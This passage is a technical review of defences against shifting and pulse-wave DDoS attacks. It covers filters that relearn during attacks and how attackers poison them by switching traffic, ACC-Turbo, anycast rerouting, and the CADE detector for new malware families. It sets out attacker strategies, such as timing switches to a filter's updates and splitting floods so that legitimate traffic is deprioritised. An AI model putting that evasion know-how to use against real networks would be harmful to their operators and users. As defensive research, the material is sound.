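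With no filter, the server handles a random 600 of the 3,000 packets, so it serves 20% of the legitimate ones. A filter that blocks small packets drops 100 legitimate packets and delivers the other 200, or 67%. The server could then handle 400 more packets. The optimal policy would use that capacity for some of the small packets, which raises the share of legitimate packets served to about 71%.

The attacker then switches to large packets. Until the filter relearns, it still blocks small packets, all of which are now legitimate. There are only 600 places for the other 2,900 packets, so about 21% of them get through. The server handles only 41 of the 300 legitimate packets.

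| Situation | Legitimate packets served |
|---|---|
| No filter | 20% |
| Filter blocks the class under attack | 67% |
| Filter blocks the previous class just after a switch | 14% |

This failure would not show up in recall, the share of attack packets that never reach the server, which is 80% with no filter and 79% with the outdated one. For a filter with a fixed capacity, the false-positive rate is more useful.

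In this example, an outdated filter lowers the share of legitimate packets the server handles by 6 percentage points compared with no filter, while a correct one raises it by 47. The filter therefore helps on average unless it is wrong at least about 88% of the time. If the attacker picked one of the three classes at random in each interval, a filter that always blocked the previous class would be right a third of the time, and the server would still handle 31% of legitimate packets. To make the filter worse than no filter, the attacker has to leave nearly every class as soon as the filter has learned it, which means keeping dwell time close to recovery time.

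A longer memory helps against an attacker who alternates between two classes. A filter that blocks both small and large packets still delivers the 100 medium ones, or 33%, and further switches between the two make no difference. If the attacker cycled through all three classes, the filter's memory would make every class look equally suspicious, and service would fall back to 20%.

### Attackers who change behaviour in every slot

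Li, Chang and Chan divide time into slots of perhaps five minutes, and the filter keeps one policy throughout each slot. Their "erratic" attacker splits a single attack distribution into non-overlapping pieces and sends a different piece in each slot. This is no more effective against a static filter than the original attack, because the pieces add up to the same distribution. An adaptive filter learns each piece correctly but one slot too late, and the next piece gets through because it has nothing in common with what the filter has learned.

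The simulation split the attacker's values for each header field into ten pieces and drew a random piece for each field in each of 40 slots. The filter had a large advantage because it knew the exact distribution of attack packets in every earlier slot, which a real filter would have to estimate from unlabelled traffic.

A filter that learned only from the previous slot dropped up to 35% of legitimate packets on average and let through about 14% of attack packets. With a memory of five slots, the filter was worse than random dropping in some slots. Learning beat not learning only with a memory of more than 20 slots. Each slot lasts five minutes, so 20 slots take up 100 minutes of the attack, a large part of the few hours that such automatic defences are meant to cover until a human expert can respond.

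The researchers also tried a cautious filter that combines what it has learned with its original assumption:

assumed attack = γ × learned attack + (1 − γ) × original assumption

With γ at 0.5, a short memory did much less harm. The filter still did worse than a static one for at least the first ten slots, and the attack occasionally got through even after the filter had been learning for a long time. Li, Chang and Chan conclude that a filter should learn slowly, if necessary by adding noise to what it has learned.

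Slow learning does not stop an attacker who can see which packets get through. In another simulation, an attacker used this information to choose its next packets, and after five rounds the filter was dropping nearly all legitimate traffic.

The advantage of not learning also depends on a good initial guess. The static filter expected random header values, and the simulated attacker chose its source networks at random, so the filter was right about that field from the start. With the bad guess, the static filter lost almost half of the legitimate packets, more than the 35% lost by the filter with a one-slot memory, although the two faced different attacks. The result therefore does not show that static filters are better in general. The clearest finding is that memory matters, because the same learning method went from harmful to helpful when the filter could look back further.

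### Relearning every minute

Tann, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Filtering DDoS Attacks from Unlabeled Network Traffic Data Using Online Deep Learning*, developed two filters that relearn much faster. Chang is a co-author of this paper as well. The filters deal with floods of web requests, where one visit is a sequence of steps such as loading a home page and then several images. Both use neural networks that process such sequences, and both follow the same loop:

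1. In a quiet period, the filter trains on normal traffic.
2. When the volume of requests surges, the defender assumes that an attack has begun and estimates roughly what share of the traffic is malicious.
3. The filter collects one minute of traffic, which is a mixture of attack and legitimate requests without labels, and trains on it.
4. The updated filter ranks requests by how suspicious they are and blacklists the sources of the worst ones, while it collects the next minute of traffic.

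The first filter, N-over-D, uses one model of normal traffic (N) and one of traffic during the attack (D). It divides each request's probability under N by its probability under D and rejects the requests with the lowest ratios. This ranking is close to the one in Li, Chang and Chan's optimal policy. D models a mixture of normal and attack traffic rather than the attack alone, but in theory the order of the requests is the same.

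The second filter, the iterative classifier, first treats every request during the attack as malicious. It trains a classifier to separate these requests from normal traffic, keeps the 40% that look most malicious, and trains again on those. The legitimate requests should gradually drop out of the malicious group.

When attacks stayed the same, learning during the attack greatly reduced false positives without anyone having to label data during it. Of the three tests, N-over-D did worst on Hulk, one of the denial-of-service tools in CIC-IDS2017, with a false-positive rate of 0.10, compared with 0.38 for the normal-traffic model alone. In the other two tests, N-over-D stayed below 0.03, while the normal-traffic model reached 0.70 and 0.26.

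The iterative classifier took 41 seconds to make one pass through the Hulk data on a data-centre graphics processor, so it could not have completed a second pass within the minute. N-over-D took 8 seconds.

*Sentry* (dos Santos, Bastos and Moraes) proposes a continually learning detector for low-volume denial-of-service attacks. *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* (Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion-detection framework with separate phases for detecting drift and adapting to it.

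### Testing the filters on shifting traffic

In *Poisoning Online Learning Filters*, Tann and Chang (2021) tested the two filters from the earlier paper against an attacker who changes the traffic during the attack. They call this poisoning, although the attacker does not need to alter stored data or supply false labels, as in poisoning through retraining labels. The attacker only needs to ensure that what the filter learns in one minute works poorly on the next minute's traffic.

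The attacker does not know which features the filter uses, what data it trained on or how often it updates. It can send a few test requests, but the filter will blacklist its address if it sends too many. It also has a sample of traffic to imitate. In one scenario, the sample is the victim's normal traffic, obtained through a compromise. In the other, it is only traffic from an ordinary attack.

A generative model produced new requests from this sample. The researchers prepared three settings, each with a different mix of request lengths, and picked one at random for each period of the attack. The filters relearned every minute and rejected 80% of all requests.

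Tann and Chang based the traffic on the same three attacks as the earlier paper. Two come from CIC-IDS2017: 17 minutes of Hulk and 20 minutes of LOIC, another flooding tool. The third is a real attack from August 2007, recorded by CAIDA, an internet measurement group. CAIDA's recording is a weaker test of false positives because it excludes as much non-attack traffic as possible.

On Hulk, when the attacker had the victim's normal traffic, the false-positive rate rose from 0.10 on the original attack to 0.63 on the shifting version for N-over-D, and from 0.04 to 0.57 for the iterative classifier. Compromising the victim made little difference on Hulk, since an attacker with only attack traffic to imitate produced rates of 0.64 for N-over-D and 0.68 for the iterative classifier.

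### Correcting the comparison

The rise from 0.10 to 0.63 overstates the damage because the two tests used different settings. In the original test, 61% of requests were attacks and the filter rejected 50% of all requests, so a perfect filter would have rejected no legitimate requests and random dropping would have rejected half of them. In the new test, the filter rejected 80% of all requests, and the other reported figures imply that about 77% of requests were attacks. Even a perfect filter would have had to reject about 13% of legitimate requests, and random dropping would have rejected 80% of them.

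On a scale where 0 is a perfect filter and 1 is random dropping, N-over-D still worsened severely, from 0.21 on the original attack to 0.74 on the shifting one. The model trained only on normal traffic improved from 0.77 to 0.22.

The next table gives false-positive rates on the shifting traffic for all three attacks, in the scenario where the attacker has the victim's normal traffic. The first and last rows are calculated from the rejection rate and the implied share of attacks.

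| Model | Hulk | LOIC | CAIDA 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 0.13 | about 0 | 0 |
| Normal traffic only | 0.28 | 0.24 | under 0.01 |
| N-over-D, relearning every minute | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| N-over-D, trained on the whole attack | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Random dropping | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A filter that rejects 80% of requests should be compared with one that rejects 80% at random. By that measure, N-over-D with one-minute updates was better than chance on Hulk and LOIC and no better than chance on the CAIDA attack. The version trained on the whole attack was slightly worse than chance on Hulk and much worse on LOIC. Tann and Chang instead compare the filters with a 50–50 random guess and describe them as worse.

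The false-negative rates are harder to use. Tann and Chang define the false-negative rate as the share of attacks that the filter lets through, so it and recall must add up to 1. But for N-over-D on Hulk, they report a false-negative rate of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85, which cannot both be true at the same threshold.

The recall figures fit the 80% rejection rate, but the false-negative rates appear to come from a threshold at which the filter accepts 80% of requests. If so, even a perfect filter would have had a false-negative rate of about 0.74 on Hulk, because it would have rejected only 20% of requests when 77% were attacks. The claim that false-negative rates at times come close to 100% is therefore weak evidence of how many attacks got through at the rejection rate the researchers set.

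Some other entries are also doubtful. For N-over-D trained on the whole Hulk attack, the paper gives false-positive rates of both 0.65 and 0.83, and only 0.83 agrees with its other figures. For the iterative classifier on LOIC, it reports a precision of 0.05, which would require attacks to make up about 2% of the traffic, when they actually make up a large majority. These figures come from the January 2022 revision. *Poisoning Online Learning Filters by Shifting on the Move* (Tann and Chang, 2023) seems to be a later version of the same work.

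### Delay, imitation or something else

Tann and Chang attribute the failure mainly to delay. The filters give the most weight to the latest traffic, so when an attacker keeps changing the traffic, the filters are always fitted to an earlier version of it. Delay probably does contribute to the failure, and the same mechanism appears in the earlier simulation by Li, Chang and Chan.

But delay can't be the whole explanation. A model trained on the entire attack has data from all three settings, so the attacker can't switch to an unfamiliar one. In the earlier simulation, a long enough memory brought the filter close to its best possible performance. Here, N-over-D did worse on Hulk and LOIC when trained on the entire attack, and about as badly either way on the CAIDA attack.

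Imitation is another possible cause. If the attack traffic looks like normal traffic, N and D will assign similar probabilities to both kinds of request, and N-over-D won't rank them usefully. Tann and Chang offer this explanation, but their experiment always combines imitation with switching, so it can't show how much each contributes to the failure.

The normal-traffic model did better than N-over-D on all three attacks, and better on the generated Hulk traffic than on the original. This is also evidence against the imitation explanation, because the model measures only resemblance to normal traffic and should have failed first if the generated requests closely resembled normal ones. Tann and Chang acknowledge that the generated traffic didn't need to be very realistic for their purpose.

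The generated traffic may simply be hard to predict. N, the model of normal traffic, would then assign it a low probability and correctly treat it as suspicious. But D, the model trained on the attack, might also assign it a low probability, because even after training it can't predict the next request well. Dividing one low probability by the other would remove the signal that N had found. This would explain why N works better alone than with D, and why more training data doesn't help, though nobody seems to have tested it. Tann and colleagues had warned in the earlier paper that the division can distort the ranking, because the networks' probabilities are not exact.

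Two more tests would separate the causes. The first would keep the generated traffic at one setting to test imitation without switching. The second would alternate unaltered attacks, for example Hulk for one minute and LOIC for the next, to test switching alone. If N-over-D failed only in the second test, delay would be the likely cause. If it failed in the first, a filter that learned faster or remembered more would probably still fail.

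The original experiment also involved only modest switching. Each period used one of three settings chosen at random, so on average one period in three repeated the previous setting. All three settings came from the same generator and were built to differ only in request length. An attacker with several unrelated tools could make larger changes, although some of these might be easier to detect.

### Making the learning interval unpredictable

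The researchers also tested a countermeasure. Their attacker needs a reasonable estimate of how often the filter updates to time its changes, even though it does not know this under the threat model. The modified filter therefore learns from the first five minutes of the attack and then updates at random intervals of one to three minutes. This should make the attacker's timing less reliable and give the filter a broader sample of the attack.

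It made little difference to N-over-D, whose results on Hulk and LOIC became slightly worse. The reported fall in its false-positive rate on the CAIDA attack, from 0.80 to 0.19, is almost certainly an error. Accuracy, precision and recall stayed identical to four decimal places, and the new rate, 0.1851, is exactly one minus the precision.

Tann and Chang say that the countermeasure significantly improves the iterative classifier. The false-negative rate did fall in five of six cases, but this is the measure that does not match its definition. The other two error measures tell a different story:

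| Attack and traffic imitated | False-positive rate, before → after | Recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hulk, normal | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.93 → 0.67 |
| LOIC, normal | 0.20 → 0.76 | 0.55 → 0.36 |
| CAIDA, normal | 0.11 → 0.03 | 0.98 → 0.93 |
| Hulk, attack | 0.68 → 0.47 | 0.68 → 0.44 |
| LOIC, attack | 0.84 → 0.57 | 1.00 → 0.52 |
| CAIDA, attack | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 0.19 |

With the countermeasure, the false-positive rate fell in four of the six cases, but recall fell in all six. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from the filter rejecting fewer requests of both kinds. The filter rejected a larger share of legitimate requests than of attack requests in four cases, up from one before the countermeasure. F1 rose in only two cases. The countermeasure clearly succeeded only against the CAIDA attack with imitated normal traffic, where the filter was already doing well.

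The test also changes two things at once, since the new intervals are both random and longer. Tann and colleagues had found earlier that longer intervals help the iterative classifier even when the attack doesn't change. On the original LOIC attack, the classifier's recall rose from 0.65 with one-minute intervals to 0.81 with two-minute ones, while its false-positive rate stayed at 0.03. A filter with a fixed two-minute interval would have been a better comparison.

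The longer first interval leaves the filter without an up-to-date model of the attack for the first five minutes, and an attack made of short pulses may be over by then.

### How quickly a filter should learn

A filter that learns quickly recovers sooner from a single switch, but it also gives the attacker more control over what the filter does next. An attacker who can predict that the filter will block whatever it saw a minute ago in effect chooses which legitimate users to block. Accuracy about past traffic doesn't prevent this, since the filter in the simulation by Li, Chang and Chan had perfect knowledge of each past slot and still did harm.

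The 2005 simulation is the better evidence for this argument, even though its filter is much cruder than a neural network. It kept the overall attack the same, varied only the filter's memory, and included a filter that didn't learn. Tann and Chang's experiment confirms that modern filters can fail badly on shifting traffic, but it doesn't show that fast learning causes the failures. Both are simulations built on recordings. AI Singapore's *Online deep learning methods for Intelligent Threat Mitigation*, a page about a project that Chang led, lists the technology as validated in the lab, so this evidence doesn't show how often real attackers try this.

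*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) found that systems whose learning rate falls quickly were more vulnerable to poisoning, so slower learning is not always safer. A likely reason is that these systems learn mostly from their earliest data and change little afterwards, so early poisoning does lasting damage. The safest learning speed therefore depends on when the attacker can influence the data. Park, Fazel and Dvijotham note in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that most research on provable protection against poisoning assumes an attacker who alters the data once, before training begins, instead of one who reacts as the system learns.

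Defenders can also update different parts of a defense at different speeds. *Defending Root DNS Servers Against DDoS Using Layered Defenses* (2022) describes a defense for the servers at the top of the internet's naming system. Its filters learn their parameters over two hours, and one of them then refreshes its entries every 20 minutes. The defense continuously runs all the filters in the background to estimate how much traffic each would drop, and considers only those that would remove at least 5% of the excess. When an attack changes, it can switch to a different filter without first learning a new one.

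This reduces the attacker's influence over the filters during an attack but doesn't remove it. The paper notes that an attacker could poison three of the filters while they learn, and suggests countering this with longer learning periods and random samples of traffic. An attacker would then have to send deceptive traffic for hours before the attack, in large enough volume to affect the sample.

The easiest safeguard for a filter like N-over-D may be the normal-traffic model it already contains. This model doesn't learn from the attack, so the attacker can't mislead it by changing tactics. It outperformed the adaptive filter on the shifting traffic but did much worse on the original attacks, so replacing the adaptive filter altogether would be a mistake. A defender could run both and compare how many requests each would reject from clients who are very likely legitimate, such as customers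 who logged in before the attack began. If the adaptive filter starts rejecting more of these requests than the normal-traffic model does, the defender can switch to the normal-traffic model within a minute, without knowing what the attacker has changed.

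## Pulse-wave attacks and the defender's reaction time

A filter that relearns every minute is too slow for a flood that lasts less than a minute. In a pulse-wave attack, the attacker sends short, intense bursts of traffic with pauses between them, usually at regular intervals. Some attackers also change the protocol or the target from one burst to the next. A burst may end before the defender can detect it, work out what distinguishes it from legitimate traffic and deploy a rule.

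Researchers have studied pulsing attacks since at least 2005. In 2017, Imperva, which sells protection against such attacks, described pulses from botnets that reached 300 gigabits per second within seconds, without the gradual build-up of an ordinary flood. According to IBTimes UK's *What is Pulse Wave?*, these attacks pulsed at least once every ten minutes and lasted from an hour to several days.

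### What happens during the pauses

SecurityWeek's *Pulse Wave DDoS Attacks Disrupt Hybrid Defenses* suggests that during a pause, the attacker's machines are probably attacking someone else. A short, powerful flood can disrupt a website for hours, so the attacker can leave and come back before the site has recovered. If one minute of traffic every ten minutes is enough to keep a site offline, the same botnet can keep ten sites offline. Counting the attack packets that got through would greatly understate this damage.

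A simulator by Khamaisi, Kiechl and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Pulse-Wave Simulator for DDoS Dataset Generation*, uses a schedule of this kind. The simulated attackers send a burst to each target in turn, then repeat the round with a different vector, the field's usual word for a method of attack. If there are n targets, and vector v has bursts of length bᵥ with a gap of sᵥ between targets, the full cycle takes

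C = Σ (n × bᵥ + (n − 1) × sᵥ), summed over the vectors

With three targets, three vectors, 60-second bursts and no gaps, a full cycle takes nine minutes. The bots send continuously, but each target gets a one-minute pulse, then two minutes of quiet, then a pulse with a different vector. Every vector returns in the next cycle, so a defender who keeps the old rules faces only switches between known vectors from the second cycle on.

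Pulses that look identical on one measurement can differ a lot on another. In one of the simulations, every pulse carried about 5 megabits per second. A pulse of connection requests (a SYN flood) had 14,874 packets per second, while a pulse of ping messages had 4,880 because its packets were larger. A rule fitted to the SYN flood's packet rate could easily miss the pings.

### How much of a pulse gets through

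In many defences, a device in the network detects the attack and an external facility decides how to respond. APNIC's *ACC-Turbo mitigates pulse-wave DDoS attacks using programmable switches* (2022) puts the total reaction time of such systems at seconds to minutes. Albert Gran Alcoz, who wrote the article, helped develop a faster alternative.

The table shows how much of a pulse gets through if the defence has to start again for each one. The second pulse length listed is the median in the measurements described below.

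| Response takes effect after | 60-second pulse | 195-second pulse | One-hour continuous flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 1 minute | 100% | 31% | 2% |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 100% | 8% |

If every pulse uses the same vector and the defence keeps its rule in place during the pauses, even a rule that took ten minutes to write blocks all later pulses from their first packet. Pulses do lasting damage to a slow defence only if the attacker changes something between them or the defence withdraws its rule when the traffic drops. How much a defender gains from reacting faster therefore depends on how often real attackers change vectors, which is harder to measure than how often they send pulses.

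### Looking for pulses at an internet exchange

Kopp and Hohlfeld (2025), in *DDoS on Repeat*, searched for pulse waves in traffic from May 1 to September 1, 2023, at a major internet exchange, where many networks connect to each other. They began with blackholed traffic, which the operator of a network under attack has asked neighbouring operators to drop.

This kind of record can easily contain pulses that never happened. An operator who turns blackholing on and off during a continuous flood leaves gaps in the record. The same thing happens if the flood moves back and forth between two routes and the exchange sees only one of them. A detector with a fixed threshold can also report a series of attacks when a single flood keeps rising above the threshold and falling below it. Kopp and Hohlfeld tried to exclude these cases in five steps:

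1. They listed blackholed traffic of more than 100 megabits per second to one target, if it came from the port numbers of 50 protocols that attackers use for amplification. In an amplification attack, the attacker sends small requests in the victim's name to other people's servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim.
2. They added matching traffic from outside the blackhole, so that switching it on and off no longer created gaps.
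3. They compared the pulses with announcements of route changes and discarded four cases in which the two patterns matched.
4. They measured the traffic to each target again, this time without a threshold and in 15-second intervals instead of one-minute ones. This gave the length of every attack and every pause.
5. They kept sequences of at least six attacks with similar lengths and fairly regular pauses. The average length had to be less than 1.5 times the median, and the entropy (a measure of how varied the values are) had to be below 2 for the lengths and 3.5 for the pauses.

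They tuned the limits in the last step by looking at the results, so other researchers might have chosen different limits. When the last step is applied directly to the attacks from the first, without the corrections in between, it finds only 50 pulsed events, some of them probably false. All five steps together find 102 events, with a total of 2,870 pulses aimed at 41 targets.

### Why 27% can also be 1.3%

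Those 2,870 pulses made up 27% of all the attacks in the data. This share counts a single flood as one attack and a pulse wave with 28 pulses, the average number, as 28 attacks. The rows of the results table add up to 10,532 attacks. If each pulsed event counts once and everything else stays the same, the share is

102 ÷ (10,532 − 2,870 + 102) = 1.3%

The text of the paper gives the total as 10,332, which makes almost no difference.

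Other attacks also came in series, but with less regular timing. If each of those series is counted as one event too, there were 3,400 events, and 3% of them were pulse waves. Pulse waves hit 41 of the 2,901 targets, or 1.4%.

The 27% is still useful for estimating how often a defence has to react, but it is weak evidence of how many attackers choose this tactic. Kopp and Hohlfeld themselves warn that studies which count every pulse separately will overestimate the number of attack campaigns.

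The pulses were also slower than the early vendor descriptions suggest. The median pulse lasted 195 seconds and the average pause was about 100 minutes. Pulses of less than a minute were uncommon, although data in 15-second intervals would blur very short ones. A defence that reacts within a minute, such as the retrained filters, could have acted on about two thirds of the median pulse, while one that needs five minutes would have reacted only after it ended.

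### Did the attackers change modes?

Attackers seem mostly not to have switched between the protocols that the study covers. DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, carried more than 80% of the attack traffic. It accounted for 99.2% of the 2,870 pulses in the pulsed events, leaving about 23 for all other protocols combined.

That figure can't settle the question, because Kopp and Hohlfeld grouped attacks into series by target, day and vector. If an attacker alternated between DNS and another protocol, the attacks would appear as two series, and either might be too short to qualify as a pulse wave.

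The rest of the data limits how many such attackers there could have been. The percentages for all attack types imply that only about 560 of the 10,532 attacks used something other than DNS. Each of these could involve at most two changes of protocol, one before it and one after. So at most about 11% of attacks could have followed a change between amplification protocols, and the true share is probably far lower.

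But the study doesn't cover attacks without amplification. If an attacker followed a DNS pulse with a SYN flood, the data would show one pulse and then nothing. The data also doesn't show changes within DNS, such as a different kind of query. The evidence that attackers send pulses, which comes from one exchange in 2023, is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they switch modes between pulses.

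Better data would have to follow an attack across several networks, and Khamaisi and colleagues say that no public dataset does this for pulse waves. Reports that an attack used several vectors cannot replace such data, because the attacker may have used them all at once rather than switching between them. For example, Khamaisi and colleagues cite an attack of 7.3 terabits per second in May 2025 that combined several kinds of flood.

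Some individual real switches have been recorded. *Anycast Agility* (Rizvi, Bertholdo and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on a company in which a botnet flooded the network with web requests until the operator blocked its addresses. About 1,000 seconds later, a different botnet attacked with both web requests for random pages and forged connection packets. The earlier block would have done little against the new addresses.

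### Ranking traffic by the congestion it causes

ACC-Turbo is a defence designed for attackers who change vectors with every pulse. It identifies the traffic that is filling up the link and delays that traffic, without needing a prior description of the attack.

*Aggregate-Based Congestion Control for Pulse-Wave DDoS Defense* (2022), the paper that introduced it, adapts an idea from about twenty years earlier. The original system looked for aggregates, which are groups of packets with something in common, such as DNS replies to one network. It could identify the aggregates behind an attack, but too slowly for pulse waves. ACC-Turbo does the same job inside a programmable switch, a network device whose owner can change how it processes packets. It works as follows:

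1. As packets arrive, the switch sorts them into clusters of similar packets. It updates the clusters as it goes and needs neither labelled examples nor a training period.
2. It ranks the clusters by how suspicious they are. The main sign is that a cluster uses a lot of bandwidth while the link is congested.
3. It gives packets from the most suspicious clusters lower priority. When the link has room, they still get through. When it doesn't, the switch drops them before it drops anything else.

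The third step works with ordinary priority queues. *In-Network Congestion Management for Security and Performance* (2024), a doctoral thesis that includes ACC-Turbo, describes how existing devices can approximate a full ranking of packets by assigning them to a small set of queues.

ACC-Turbo responds to an attack in less than a second, according to APNIC. It saves most of the time by not sending data to an external facility for analysis. It also runs continuously, so it doesn't wait for traffic to cross a threshold.

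A defence that runs on a switch can still depend on the attack type. The survey *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (2025) describes two earlier systems that also use programmable switches. Poseidon divides the work between switches and ordinary servers, and operators write policies for handling attacks. Jaqen detects and mitigates a wide range of floods on the switch. ACC-Turbo differs mainly in not needing a list of possible attacks beforehand.

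In an invented example, a link carries up to 10 Gbps. Legitimate users send 4 Gbps, including 0.2 Gbps of DNS replies and 0.2 Gbps of replies from NTP, which computers use to set their clocks. The attacker sends a 20 Gbps pulse of DNS replies, then a 20 Gbps pulse of NTP replies. The table shows how much legitimate traffic gets through.

| Defence | DNS pulse | NTP pulse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
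| Rule that blocks DNS replies | 95% | 40% |
| Lower priority for the largest cluster | 97% | 97% |

The last row leaves out the fraction of a second that the switch takes to react. Once the attacker changes protocol, the outdated blocking rule does slightly worse than no defence.

Lowering priority is also a milder response than filtering when the defence makes a mistake. If a popular broadcast raises legitimate traffic to 8 Gbps when there is no attack, ACC-Turbo may put the viewers' packets at the back of the queue, but they still get through because the link has room for all the traffic. A filter that mistook the broadcast for an attack would cut the viewers off.

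### Where ranking by volume fails

An attacker who understands this method can try to make legitimate traffic look like the attack. In the same example, the attacker could divide the 20 Gbps into ten kinds of traffic that the switch places in separate clusters of 2 Gbps each. The legitimate web traffic forms a single cluster of 3 Gbps, so a switch that ranks clusters only by bandwidth gives it the lowest priority. The attack then fills the link and no web traffic gets through, compared with 42% if there were no defence.

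How exposed ACC-Turbo is to this depends on how many clusters the switch keeps and how it measures the similarity of packets. With only a few clusters, the switch may group the attack traffic back together, but it is also more likely to group legitimate packets with attack packets and give them the same low priority.

The method has other limits. A Slowloris attack ties up a server's connections without filling the link, so lowering the priority of its packets has almost no effect. The switch also has to be upstream of the bottleneck. If a pulse fills the link that leads to the switch, many legitimate packets are lost before the switch can prioritise them. Finally, ACC-Turbo runs on Intel's Tofino chip, but a network with conventional switches would have to replace some of them.

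Quick detection can also produce many false alarms. *SweepSketch* (2026) presents a detector for carpet-bombing attacks, which spread traffic over many addresses in a network. It is meant to raise the alarm before the attack ends. On about eight hours of entirely legitimate traffic, the detector initially raised 1,164 alarms. Further checks and waiting periods reduced the count to 44 alarms in 10 episodes, or 1.24 episodes an hour.

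All the false alarms came from one of the 5,712 groups of addresses active in the recording. Legitimate bursts there reached 3,346 packets per measurement window, compared with the usual 102 to 510. A burst of that size looks much like the start of a pulse, and a detector that has to decide immediately can't wait to see which it is. An hourly false alarm would be a serious problem if each one blocked a customer, but would probably be tolerable if it only lowered the priority of some traffic on a link with spare capacity.

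### Rerouting the attack

Operators can also respond to a flood by spreading it across sites. Many large internet services run copies of the same server at several sites under one address, an arrangement called anycast. The internet's routing system sends each user's traffic to one of these sites, usually one nearby. During an attack, the operator can change the route announcements to move some traffic from an overloaded site to others with spare capacity.

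Rizvi and colleagues prepare for this with a playbook. To build it, the operator tries different route announcements on a spare block of addresses before any attack and records where the traffic goes. In one test with three sites, the Amsterdam site received 68% of the address blocks. Making its route look one step longer reduced this to 37%, and three steps longer reduced it to about 16%.

When an attack begins, the operator first needs to know how large it is, which is difficult if most packets are lost before they reach the server. Rizvi and colleagues estimate the size from traffic that they know to be legitimate, such as regular test queries:

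true load = load received × (normal rate of test queries ÷ rate received)

In a 2015 attack on one of the internet's root DNS servers, the rate of test queries reaching the server fell from 33.08 a second to 1.85. The server was receiving 370,000 queries a second, and scaling that by the same ratio gives an estimated true load of about 6.6 million. Other root servers reported 5.1 million. The estimate is close enough to choose a response from the playbook, and like ACC-Turbo, the method needs no examples of the attack.

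Rerouting is much slower, though. Route changes take time to spread across the internet, and Rizvi and colleagues wait at least five minutes between changes. If three attempts fail, the system hands the problem to a human operator. Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that rerouting has limited value against attacks shorter than five minutes, which would include the median pulse in Kopp and Hohlfeld's data.

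A slow response can still help with later pulses. Rizvi and colleagues replayed the attack on the company in a simulation with three sites. The web requests overloaded Amsterdam, and the system began to move traffic away. The attack stopped after 90 seconds, while the routes were still changing. The new routes were still in place when the second botnet attacked, and they spread its traffic over all three sites. Amsterdam handled the load, even though the attacker had changed both the method and the machines.

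Changing the attack method alone does not weaken this defence. In a replay of a 2017 flood of DNS queries, the attacker began querying different names after 4,750 seconds. A filter that recognised the old names would have needed an update, but the routes worked as well as before because they depend only on the source and volume of traffic.

The attacker therefore has to change where the traffic comes from. In the company's case, the second botnet happened to send much of its traffic from Asia and South America, which suited the new routes. A botnet concentrated near one of the other sites might have overloaded that site. If the sources change faster than the routes can, Rizvi and colleagues say, the operator has to give each site enough capacity for the worst load it might receive. With three sites and an attack of 300,000 packets a second, each site could need capacity for all 300,000, compared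 with only 100,000 if the traffic were spread evenly.

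## Flagging inputs from a new attack family

A traffic flood can be detected by the congestion it causes, whatever kind of traffic it contains. A malicious program file causes no congestion, so if it belongs to a new family (a group of malicious programs with common code or behaviour), the only early sign may be that it resembles nothing in the detector's training data.

A defender can look for that sign with a monitor, a second program that runs alongside the detector. The detector classifies an input as malicious or benign, or by family. The monitor estimates whether the detector's training data contained anything similar enough to make that classification trustworthy.

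A classifier's confidence is a poor way to flag inputs from a new attack family. A classifier trained on eight families divides a total probability of 1 among those eight, so it may assign a file from a ninth family to one of them with high confidence.

The current form of this approach dates from 2021, when *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues) introduced a monitor that learns a distance measure from labelled examples. An older system, Transcend (2017), already compared each input with the members of a class, but it used a ready-made measure of dissimilarity. Such measures tend to become uninformative when each input has thousands of features.

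### A learned measure of distance

CADE uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The first, the encoder, compresses an input's features into a few numbers, and the second tries to rebuild the features from those numbers. For Android malware, CADE compresses 1,340 features into 7 numbers. These numbers are coordinates, so each program is a point, and d is the distance between any two programs.

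Training minimises the sum

loss = reconstruction error + λ × contrastive loss

The reconstruction error penalises the encoder for discarding information. The contrastive loss compares pairs of training inputs. It is d² for two inputs of the same class, which pulls them together. For two inputs of different classes, it is (m − d)² if they are closer than a margin m and zero otherwise, which pushes them apart until the distance between them reaches m. Yang, Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and m to 10.

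After training, each known class forms a tight cluster. Inputs from a new attack family should fall outside all of these clusters, but the loss doesn't guarantee this because training only arranges the classes it has examples of, so the separation has to be tested experimentally.

To decide whether an input is an outlier, CADE takes four steps:

1. It averages the points in each class to find the centre.
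2. For each class, it finds the median distance from the members to the centre, written d̃, and how much the distances usually differ from it: MAD = 1.4826 × the median of |d − d̃|. The constant makes this figure comparable to a standard deviation.
3. It scores a new input against each class as |d − d̃| ÷ MAD, where d is now the input's distance from that class's centre.
4. It keeps the lowest of these scores and flags the input if even that one is above 3.5.

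In an invented example, a detector knows two families with five members each.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' distances from the centre | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.0, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 3.5 |
| Median distance | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| MAD | 0.148 | 0.593 |
| Largest distance that avoids a flag | 1.52 | 4.08 |

A new file lies 1.8 from the centre of A and 9.0 from the centre of B. Its scores are 5.4 and 11.8, so CADE flags it. A second file lies 7.0 from the centre of A and 3.5 from the centre of B. Its scores are 40.5 and 2.5, so CADE accepts it as a member of B. CADE flags the first file even though it is closer to a known family, because A's members lie so close together that 1.8 is unusually far from their centre.

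The rule also flags a file only 0.3 from the centre of A, which scores 4.7, even though such a file is about as typical of A as a file can be. This does little harm if analysts work through a ranked list, because CADE ranks flagged files by their distance from the nearest centre and this one would come last. It would matter more in a system that acted on every flag automatically.

### Explaining what is unfamiliar

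An analyst who receives a flagged file also needs to know what is strange about it. CADE finds the nearest known class and uses the training file closest to that class's centre as a reference. It then searches for a small set of features that, when copied from the reference into the flagged file, bring the file as close to the centre as possible.

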